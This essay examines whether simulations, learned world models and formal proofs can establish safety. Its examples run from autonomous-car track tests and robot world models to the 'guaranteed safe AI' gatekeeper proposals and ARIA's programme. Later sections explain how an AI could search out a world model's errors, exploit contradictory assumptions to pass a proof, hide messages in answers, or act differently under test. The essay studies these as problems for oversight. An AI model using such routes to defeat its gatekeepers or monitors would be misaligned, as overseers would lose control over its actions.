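They also replayed the logs of the six unsafe runs to find out what Apollo had done wrong. In the collision, it had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, including the one in M3, its planner switched back and forth between yielding and going first. So perception was the likely cause of only the collision, and a perfect model of the sensors would not have been enough to predict the other five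 unsafe runs.

Engineers could try to make the simulator conservative by subtracting a margin from every simulated distance. In the worst run of M3, the real car came 3.91 m closer to the pedestrian than the simulated one. With a margin that large, a case would count as safe only if its simulated distance were more than 6.41 m, and none of the seven cases would qualify. A more useful model would include each source of the mismatch separately, by varying the pedestrian's start time as much as the hand-operated trigger does, adding the slope of the road, and allowing for every plan Apollo might choose from the same data.

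### Confirming a failure and confirming safety

A simulator that predicts a failure and a verifier that proves safety make claims of different logical forms. If C is the set of conditions, the claims about the real machine are

failure: for some c in C, the machine fails

safety: for every c in C, the machine does not fail

One collision on the track establishes the first claim, however poor the simulator was. No finite number of safe runs establishes the second, because start time, walking distance and pause can be combined in infinitely many ways. Repeating a single combination isn't conclusive either when the car behaves differently from run to run, as it did in M3, which was safe in two runs out of three.

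For the same reason, a safe replay does not disprove a predicted failure. F1 was unsafe in two of its four runs, and if that is its true rate, two safe replays in a row would happen a quarter of the time. A confirmed failure is also better evidence that the car can fail than that the simulator is accurate. F1's two unsafe runs had different causes, missed detection in one and indecisive planning in the other, so the simulated run is unlikely to have predicted both.

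An engineer could test one of the 3,464 braking cells that the search falsified by driving at a soft obstacle from that cell's distance and speed, and might confirm the failure in an afternoon. There is no such test to confirm the 6,536 verified cells.

Errors in safe verdicts are also easier to overlook. About 26 of the 1,294 simulated pedestrian cases were unsafe. Suppose 62.5% of those, or 16, are also unsafe on the track. If only 1% of the other 1,268 cases are unsafe on the track, the simulation missed about 13 failures, nearly as many as it correctly predicted. Engineers who replay only the predicted failures will never see the missed ones. Fremont and colleagues found the failure in M3 because they spent most of their track time on cases that were safe in simulation.

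Replays can still put a limit on the error rate, as test approaches did for the braking car. If the real car passed 300 cases drawn at random from those with a safe verdict, the error rate would be at most about 1%, at 95% confidence. At 25 runs per half-day, this would take 12 half-days for one junction and one pedestrian. The experiment's seven cases cannot give such a limit for the whole scenario, because the team chose them by hand. Even with a random sample, the limit would hold only for the simulation's mix of start times and pauses.

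### Camera-guided robots in generated video

Robots that pick up objects are cheaper to test than cars, and recent comparisons between simulated and physical robots have used many more runs. These comparisons are also more relevant to cameras, because the software that controls the robots, called a policy, is usually a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

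In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) trained the video generator Veo 2 on recordings of robots to make it a world model. The model takes the current images from a two-armed robot's four cameras and the robot's next movements, and generates the images that should follow. The policy responds to these images with new movements, and the cycle repeats.

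The team checked the model against more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar scenes, it ranked eight versions of a policy accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team then changed the scenes, for example by adding a toy or asking for an unfamiliar object, and built real copies of the changed scenes. For the best version of the policy, the model correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would hurt performance the most. The videos also showed a cause: the robot reached for a banana when told to pick up a pink brush.

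A correct ranking helps a developer choose between versions, but a safety claim depends on how often the chosen version fails. A model that underestimates success rates on average can still miss particular failures, so underestimating them does not make it conservative in the sense that a safety proof needs.

The team also used the model to search for dangerous behaviour. They edited hazards into the images, watched what the policy did in the generated video, and reproduced some of the unsafe behaviour on the real robot. This uses the asymmetry well, because the search is harmless and a single replay on the robot is enough to confirm an unsafe behaviour.

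### Failures for the wrong reason

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) tests whether learned world models also get the details of failures right. In the physical part of the study, a G1 humanoid robot made 400 attempts at sweeping up trash or collecting clothes, using four versions of a policy for each task. Six learned world models simulated the same policies from corresponding starting conditions. Experts then sorted the failures into planning errors, such as going for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one.

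On average, the models misjudged how often each kind of error occurred by 9 to 24 percentage points. The smallest of these figures may be partly chance, because the frequencies changed by about 6 points when the team repeated the same runs in RoboTwin, a conventional robot simulator. The team did not repeat the runs on the real robot. The models were also inconsistent between tasks. The model that best tracked which policy versions failed at which stage of sweeping had a correlation of 0.47 with the real robot on that task, but only 0.05 on collecting clothes. Both correlations are very rough because each task had only four policy versions.

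In another part of the study, Zhang, Tang and colleagues used RoboTwin rather than a physical robot as the reference. They looked for small changes of scene that sharply altered a policy's success rate. In one case, turning a bottle a further 20° reduced the success rate from 100% to 0%. Of the seven learned world models tested, two predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change and four predicted an improvement. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, the models understated the size of the change in 95.2% of comparisons. Almost any imprecise model would tend to do this, because the team had selected pairs with large changes. But a safe verdict is most likely to be wrong in such cases, as with M3 on the track.

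*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) supports using learned world models to monitor a running machine. Akinwande and colleagues cite it as evidence that failures found in learned world models transfer to real systems, but the experiment did not test this. Ward and colleagues trained a world model only on successful runs of a two-armed robot, which a remote technician steered as it plugged in cables in a data centre. They then used the model's uncertainty about the next images and joint positions as an alarm. It classified 92.0% of test runs correctly on average, but there were only 7 normal runs and 9 failures. The failures had already happened on the real robot, and nobody predicted them in the model and then reproduced them on the robot.

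### Benchmarks and field tests

In July 2026, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI concluded that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge a learned world model in safety-critical use. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, explain that early benchmarks measured how good generated video looks. Newer ones test whether the video obeys physical laws or helps robots learn, but a model with a high score can still represent physics poorly or perform badly when conditions change. The fidelity scores of the braking surrogates had a similar limitation. WorldFailBench, which appeared three months after the brief, comes closer to what a safety case needs, but its physical runs cover only two household tasks.

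One of the brief's examples illustrates Brian Cantwell Smith's point that a simulation doesn't test the model behind it. If a learned world model understates how easily a car skids in rain, a car trained in it may learn to drive too fast and still pass a test in the same model. Zhang, Wald and colleagues therefore want regulators to keep requiring rigorous field tests until better methods exist, and to continue monitoring after deployment. They also say the developer should not define the test conditions alone. In the pedestrian experiment, the researchers used the simulator's results to help choose track cases, which finds failures efficiently but can miss failures that don't appear in the simulator.

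Stanford's institute has received money from Nvidia and Google, and Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote the brief, runs World Labs, a company that builds learned world models. These ties are a reason to treat the brief's optimism about the technology with caution, but they give little reason to doubt its warning that nobody can yet certify it.

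## Guaranteed safe AI and the same objection at larger scale

The machines in the earlier cases each have one job, such as stopping a car, but some AI researchers want similar proofs for systems that could do almost anything. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that proof is the only way to keep control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task as well as a human expert. They reasoned that even a superintelligent machine cannot do what is provably impossible. They want hardware that runs an AI program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys stated rules, and similar locks on drones, chip factories and machines that make DNA.

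With such a lock, an untrusted AI would submit a program or a design together with a proof, and a small checking program, the gatekeeper, would accept the submission only if the proof was correct. The gatekeeper would not have to examine the AI's neural network. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people could use the work of an AI that they neither understand nor trust. But a proof that a design is harmless requires a mathematical description of whatever the design might harm.

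### A guarantee relative to a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave this family of proposals a name and a common structure. The 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Clark Barrett, who later worked on the emergency-braking proof. A guaranteed safe AI system has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
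- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Let M be the set of worlds that the world model allows, and p the highest acceptable probability of harm. The verifier then has to show that

for every w in M, the probability of harm in w is at most p

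The result applies to the actual world only if that world is in M, which is the model-validity claim again. Dalrymple and colleagues define the guarantee as holding "with respect to the world model", so they agree with their critics about what the proof establishes but disagree about whether anyone can build a good enough M.

Leaving out the world model would not help, because the verifier could then check only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, not whether what happens afterwards is harmful. McCarthy drew the same distinction for the airport program.

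The world model M can represent two kinds of uncertainty. It assigns probabilities where people have grounds for them. Otherwise, it lists the possibilities and the verifier has to assume the worst case, as it did with the ranges in the mountain-car model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the second way, since an accurate model of a human being would itself be an artificial general intelligence. M would list everything that each person might do, and the proof would have to hold for all of it.

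They rank six ways to obtain a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Check or safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | none |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | none specified |
| 2 | a learned generator of models of cause and effect | test whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed |
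| 3 | models of cause and effect, perhaps generated by machine | human experts audit them completely |
| 4 | models of real phenomena | a proof that they correctly simplify the fundamental laws of physics |
| 5 | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world | no check needed |

The braking car's learned world model would be at Level 1. The checks at Levels 2 to 4 compare a model with published theories, experts' knowledge or physics. All of these rest on earlier measurements, so the checks can bring a great deal of evidence to a new model, but they do not supply facts about the particular case. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from data.

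Level 5 avoids the problem but rules out most statements about harm, because a property that holds in every possible world cannot depend on how this one works. Ladkin's reply to Fetzer, which used a specification that is a logical truth, had the same limitation.

### Three claims about a DNA synthesiser

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, attended the workshop where the group drafted the paper. The group offered him co-authorship, but he did not believe the central claims. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says the framework only moves the problem, because someone now has to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

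Andrew Dickson made a similar case in 2024. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 after engineers proved that its landing software was free of certain internal errors. The proof did not cover the atmosphere, the parachute or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. At those rates, removing every software failure would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

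Both critics also discuss DNA synthesisers, which produce DNA with any sequence the user types in. Somebody could use one to make a dangerous virus. The two sides have at least three different guarantees in mind, which need very different world models.

The most ambitious guarantee is that nothing the machine makes will harm anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues come close to this when they suggest that a specification for automated medical research could limit how harmful the resulting molecules may be. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated a very simple cell of 2 billion atoms for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating one for a year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much computation, even if human cells were equally simple. Hatfield-Dodds says that the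 proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that biologists cannot identify about 40% of human RNA.

But a proof of safety does not need a precise prediction. Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, replied to the critics with a narrower guarantee, that a given virus cannot infect human cells. One would pair every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, model a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius for each pair, and check whether the viral protein could help the virus enter. If no pair allows entry, the virus cannot infect anyone. Ammann accepts that the method would also reject some useful gene therapies.

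This is far easier than simulating a body. Suppose a virus has 30 proteins and human cells have 3,000 on their surfaces, which makes 90,000 pairs. A cautious model has to clear every pair before the virus passes. If it fails to clear one harmless pair in 10,000, and such failures are independent, an average harmless virus will have nine uncleared pairs, and only about one harmless virus in 8,000 will pass. The model of the membrane therefore has to be very accurate as well as cautious, and only laboratory work can show whether it is. The guarantee also covers only infection, and some DNA codes for toxins that do harm without a virus entering a cell.

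Omohundro says that he and Tegmark meant something even simpler. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably refuse to make anything else. Proving this requires a model of the machine's software, its chip and the ways someone might tamper with it. Sensors would detect tampering and erase the cryptographic keys the machine needs to run. The proof involves no biology because the board has already judged which sequences are harmless, so the objection about simulating bodies does not apply.

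Dickson also objects that a buyer cannot easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, with no manufacturing fault or hidden back door. He concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspection. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, still listed how an outsider can know that a proof belongs to a particular system among the problems to be solved.

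### Known laws and unknown cells

Dickson wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro replied that everyday physics does have such a set. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity cover everything in ordinary human experience. This combined theory holds for energies up to at least 10¹¹ electronvolts, and chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts.

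Some participants in the discussion that followed doubted this strong claim about the laws. Even if it is true, deriving useful results from the laws is difficult. An oxygen nucleus contains 16 protons and neutrons, but one participant defending Omohundro's claim estimated that supercomputers can calculate the behaviour of only about two from the theory of quarks. Physicists therefore use simpler theories for nuclei, molecules and fluids. Another participant said that physicists often choose these approximations by looking at measurements, and that somebody who knew only quantum field theory could not predict the exotic forms of ice that appear under high pressure.

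Omohundro pointed out that a proof need not follow every particle. A mass m on a spring of stiffness k has the energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

where x is how far the spring is stretched and v is the speed. Without friction, E never changes, so the mass can never be further than √(2E/k) from its resting place. If E is 2 joules and k is 100 newtons per metre, that distance is 20 cm, however long the mass swings. This is a proof about the unlimited future that needs no simulation. But the value of k comes from stretching an actual spring, and nobody knows of a similar quantity that limits what a virus does to a patient or what a reader does after seeing a message.

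The laws also don't specify a system's initial state. Dickson mentions that scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole brain at that level of detail would take 1.4 million petabytes. Ammann replies that complete data are unnecessary when the world model allows for a range of starting states. That is true when researchers know the range and can show that every state in it leads to an acceptable result. They can often do this for the temperature in a power station, but they have to run trials to find out how a person reacts to a new drug.

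In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, Omohundro (2024) asked the members of a mailing list in August what they would like him to explain. Jobst Heitzig answered that proofs can only be about a formal model, and that since all models are wrong to some extent, he was unsure what the guarantee guaranteed. He thought that probabilities described human behaviour and unique catastrophes poorly, and that planning for the worst case would be more natural.

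### When caution blocks everything

Ammann mainly answers the objection that all models are wrong by arguing that a model can be inexact and still be true. A model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 49. A world model that is deliberately vague in this way is called conservative.

The cost of this vagueness is easiest to see from the gatekeeper's side. Let D be the set of actions that would really do harm, and B the set of actions that might do harm according to the world model. The gatekeeper blocks everything in B. The arrangement is safe if

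D ⊆ B

and it is useful only if B leaves out enough of the actions that people want. A more cautious world model makes B larger. Perception contracts had a similar limit.

In an online discussion of the 2024 paper, a critic applied this to AI systems that write software. Some programs exploit a zero-day, a security flaw that defenders do not yet know about. The world model has to distinguish such programs from safe ones, or the gatekeeper can never let any code run. The critic thought that making this distinction would take nearly as much intelligence as the AI has, and that caution would not make it easier.

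Another participant gave the example of a programmer who can prove that a program never overruns its memory or never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is far harder to prove that the program will never send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in somebody's old database server. The bug is in the server, so the proof would need a model of every server the program might reach.

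A defender of the proposal replied that how much of the world the model has to include depends on the specification. One can prove that a cryptographic protocol is secure, under stated assumptions, without a model of the people who use it. To prove that an AI never sends data outside one approved channel, one needs a model of the computer and its connections, but not of the servers beyond them. This is a good reply for an isolated system, but the original problem remains for an AI that has to send requests to other people's servers as part of its work.

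Ammann also proposes limiting what the AI can communicate through its answers. The gatekeeper would accept a solution only if it came with a proof that it is correct and that no other solution exists. The AI could then only give the one right answer or decline. That choice conveys at most one bit of information, so the AI could not hide a message in its answer. A commenter who broadly agreed with Hatfield-Dodds asked Ammann what share of economically valuable work could meet this condition. Writing an essay or designing a house clearly could not, since both have many acceptable solutions.

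Ammann considers natural language too open for a guaranteed safe chatbot. She recommends the approach for fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains. The objection about blocking everything is much weaker there, because engineers can say which states of a grid are dangerous and allow a margin around them.

### Searching for the model's mistakes

An error in a world model is more likely to matter when an AI chooses its actions by consulting the model, whereas an error in a weather model is equally likely to matter whether or not anyone knows about it. Suppose the gatekeeper's world model wrongly approves one in 10,000 harmful plans. If an AI submits ten harmful plans by accident, the chance that one gets through is about 0.1%. If it searches a million harmful plans for ones the model approves, it will find about 100.

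The taxiing aircraft was a small example, because it left the taxiway under optimised image disturbances but not under random ones of the same maximum size.

This can happen even if the AI is not hostile. Suppose people ask for the cheapest bridge that satisfies a set of design rules, and the rules don't cover ship collisions. Stronger piers cost more, so the search will tend towards piers too weak to survive one. One participant in the discussion with Omohundro said that he could easily design a bridge that followed modern design principles and still collapsed. The principles work because the people who apply them want the bridge to stand. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, and this is one of his main reasons for wanting proofs.

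He is right that a proof has an advantage here. If the actual world really is in M, the proof covers every action the AI could choose, and searching is useless. But search makes any gap in M much more important. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for errors in the world model by estimating how often they occur. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that is safe in the model for n steps should be safe in reality with a probability of at least

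(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a world model has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each step, independent of earlier steps, the chance that it is right for 1,000 steps in a row is only about 37%. Raising that to 99% requires an error rate of about one in 100,000. An engineer might estimate the error rate by comparing the model's predictions with a record of ordinary operation, but an AI that steers towards the model's errors would meet them far more often than estimated. The limit on the error rate therefore has to hold for whatever actions the AI selects.

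Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible if AI is dangerous at all. A system could seize power only by carrying out complicated plans reliably, which would require predicting the world well. This makes it plausible that good predictions are possible, but the world model has a harder task than the system seeking power, because it has to be right about every plan that the gatekeeper might approve rather than just one. The system's knowledge may also exist only as billions of parameters in a neural network, which no expert can audit.

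Ammann therefore adds safeguards in case the world model is wrong. In one design, an advanced AI controls a system, with a simpler controller as backup. The verifier checks only that the backup could still return the system to safety after the next two steps, and the backup takes over as soon as this is in doubt. A monitor also compares observations with the world model's predictions. Short horizons help because errors have less time to accumulate. Hatfield-Dodds objected that monitoring would be pointless if people believed the guarantee. That seems unfair, since Platzer's verified systems also use monitors in case the model is wrong, but the need for monitoring does confirm that the guarantee is conditional. The safeguards also require a fallback, such as disconnecting part of a power grid, and no equivalent exists for a virus that has begun to spread.

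### Software, machines and living things

How serious these difficulties are depends largely on how much of the physical world the specification mentions.

| Domain | What the world model has to describe | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | programs, processors, memory and network messages | test parts that somebody designed to match the model |
| Engineered machines | also motion, materials, sensors and weather | measure the machine, add margins and sample its surroundings |
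| Biology and society | also cells, patients, readers and institutions | run experiments, which are slow and sometimes unethical |

Proofs about software have the best record. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by teams of testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. According to ARIA (2026), the agency that funds Ammann's programme, such a proof shows "that a system's behaviour is confined to its specification".

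Hardware can violate the model even when the proof is about a program. Such proofs normally assume that a memory cell changes only when the program writes to it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain cells so often that electrical interference changes their neighbours, and attackers have used this to steal cryptographic keys. Omohundro, who raised the example himself, says that defenders have been losing ground to these attacks as memory chips have become denser. He proposes adding the electrical effect to the model and then proving that no program can trigger it. That would deal with Rowhammer, but not with similar effects that nobody has discovered yet.

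For engineered machines, the guarantee usually depends on assumptions about parts and people. In 2015, researchers published a formal verification of part of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision, and used simulations to examine many of the problems it uncovered. They assumed that the aircraft would respond correctly to commands and had no mechanical faults. Engineers can test these assumptions on an aircraft, and two aircraft can approach each other in a fairly manageable number of ways. A proof about a system that uses a camera must also cover an open-ended range of surroundings, which is what made the taxiing and braking proofs so hard to transfer.

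In the third domain, it is hard even to state what the proof should show. Dickson gives the example of guaranteeing that a chatbot never spreads misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody posts it with the wrong date, and the chatbot's developer cannot know who will post what. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as harm must be incomplete. Young proposes limits that hardware enforces regardless of what the software does. These limits, like the list of permitted DNA sequences, provide a guarantee about a machine in place of one about people.

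Ammann also hopes to apply formal methods to scientific models of climate and epidemics, but says that this may mean verifying consistency instead of correctness. In 1985, Brian Cantwell Smith had recommended the term "relative consistency" for all proofs about programs.

A single system may need models from all three domains. Dalrymple and colleagues would combine strong models of the engineering with weaker ones of society. This is sensible, but a guarantee about harm to people can be no better than the weakest model it depends on. A perfect proof about an insulin pump's software would not protect a patient if the model of how insulin affects blood sugar were wrong.

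### Bridges and aircraft also rest on models

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the objection is "fully general" because every way of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be mistaken, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They compare AI with bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theoretical understanding later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Omohundro adds that people use about 5 million bridges every day and that collapses are rare enough to make the news.

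This is a good answer to anyone who concludes that guarantees based on models are worthless. An engineer's calculation that a bridge will hold is also a deduction about a model, and that is no reason to refuse to cross. But people also trust bridges because engineers break samples of steel to measure its strength, build in large margins, inspect bridges in use, and have learned from many collapses. The 0.4% figure itself comes from counting real bridges. The comparison shows that people can gather enough evidence for a model to trust their lives to it, but not that anyone has such evidence for a world model of what an advanced AI might do.

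Such evidence will probably be harder to gather for AI than for bridges. Bridges resemble one another, and although a collapse harms people nearby, engineers can still improve the next design. A new kind of AI may have no close predecessor, and Dalrymple and colleagues worry most about failures from which humanity could not recover. Unlike the wind and traffic that act on a bridge, an AI system or an attacker may also search for weak points.

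Even bridges can fail because of something outside the model. In March 2024, a container ship lost power and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed, killing six people. Omohundro cited this as the kind of flaw that provable design should prevent. Another participant asked how to prove that the ship would not lose power. The proof is impossibly complicated at the level of basic physics and trivial in a circuit diagram, where a power source never fails, and no level of detail in between is obviously the right one. Omohundro answered that nobody can prevent all physical failures, but that engineers can limit their probability and the damage they do. This is a sensible aim, and the probabilities would have to come from records of real generators.

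Dalrymple and colleagues go further and say that if nobody can build a sufficiently accurate world model, then presumably nobody can ensure safety by any other method either. That doesn't quite follow, because doctors knew from experience that aspirin was fairly safe long before anyone could explain how it worked. A real-world trial includes every influence present at the time, even those nobody has thought of, but its results cover only the conditions of the trial. A proof can cover untried conditions if the model includes them. Aircraft manufacturers use both methods, and Dalrymple and colleagues have good reason to say that tests alone would be a poor basis for trusting an AI that might behave differently when it recognises a test.

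### ARIA's programme in late 2026

The largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice is a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million in funding. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, designed it to show that advanced AI could run systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

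The programme has since changed course twice. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part that was to develop specialised AI for the purpose and moved its £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that commercial AI had improved faster than he expected and would soon be able to do most of the cancelled teams' planned work. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

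ARIA attributes the second change to the pace of AI progress too, which had disproved the assumption that developers might keep the most dangerous AI systems from becoming openly available. In her May 2026 plan, Ammann adds that an early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The cyber-physical projects from the first round will run to their planned end. One of them studies the supply of medicines, and its team has interviewed more than 80 people in that industry. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme also began inviting proposals for a small number of further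 projects on 4 September 2026, with a first deadline of 31 October. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

The programme has moved to the domain that needs the least physical modelling. ARIA did not say it made the change because world models proved too difficult, so the change is not an admission that the critics were right. Ammann still plans to extend the work to cyber-physical systems as the tools mature. Hatfield-Dodds had called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration that might prove him wrong. The eight projects may well show that AI can greatly reduce the effort software proofs require, but they will provide little evidence about guarantees for grids or laboratories.

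### When proofs become cheap

In 2024, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but saw much less evidence that it would help with models of the physical world. He argued that human experts had already spent millions of hours on physics and biology, and that adding AI experts might not change much.

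AI has become much better at proofs. In her reply to the critics, Ammann reported that the success rate of AI systems on miniF2F, a set of test problems for automated provers, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Her May 2026 plan cites a 2025 *Nature* paper by Hubert and colleagues on AI that reasons formally at the level of mathematical olympiads. Many AI provers write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. When a theorem about numbers has a Lean proof, almost the only thing left to check is that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. A theorem about a car also depends on a model-validity claim, which Lean cannot check.

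Ammann expects the same shift, writing that as AI produces more proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of her programme therefore develops ways for a small group of people to audit the assumptions behind the work of many AI agents, for example by showing the auditors edge cases and counterexamples. They will need this help because an AI can write a world model far faster than an expert can read it.

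Faster proofs should also help engineers improve their models. If a proof like the one for the greyscale braking system took minutes, engineers could repeat it with a different limit on the camera's error or a different range for the sun's position, find out which assumptions the result depends on, and measure those first. They could also use more detailed models, which need less caution and block fewer harmless actions.

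But a powerful prover can also exploit a carelessly built model. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. If two of a world model's assumptions contradict each other, an AI can use them to prove that the system is safe, and the checker will rightly accept the proof. People will overlook such a conflict more easily in a complicated model, and a system that searches for the shortest proof is quite likely to find it. Engineers can guard against this by asking the AI to prove that the system is unsafe as well, because the model must be inconsistent if both proofs succeed.

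That test takes almost no effort once proofs are easy to produce, but it detects only contradictions. The braking car's 5 m limit on overestimates is consistent but may still be false on a winter evening. Running the test approaches that would support the limit takes as long as before.
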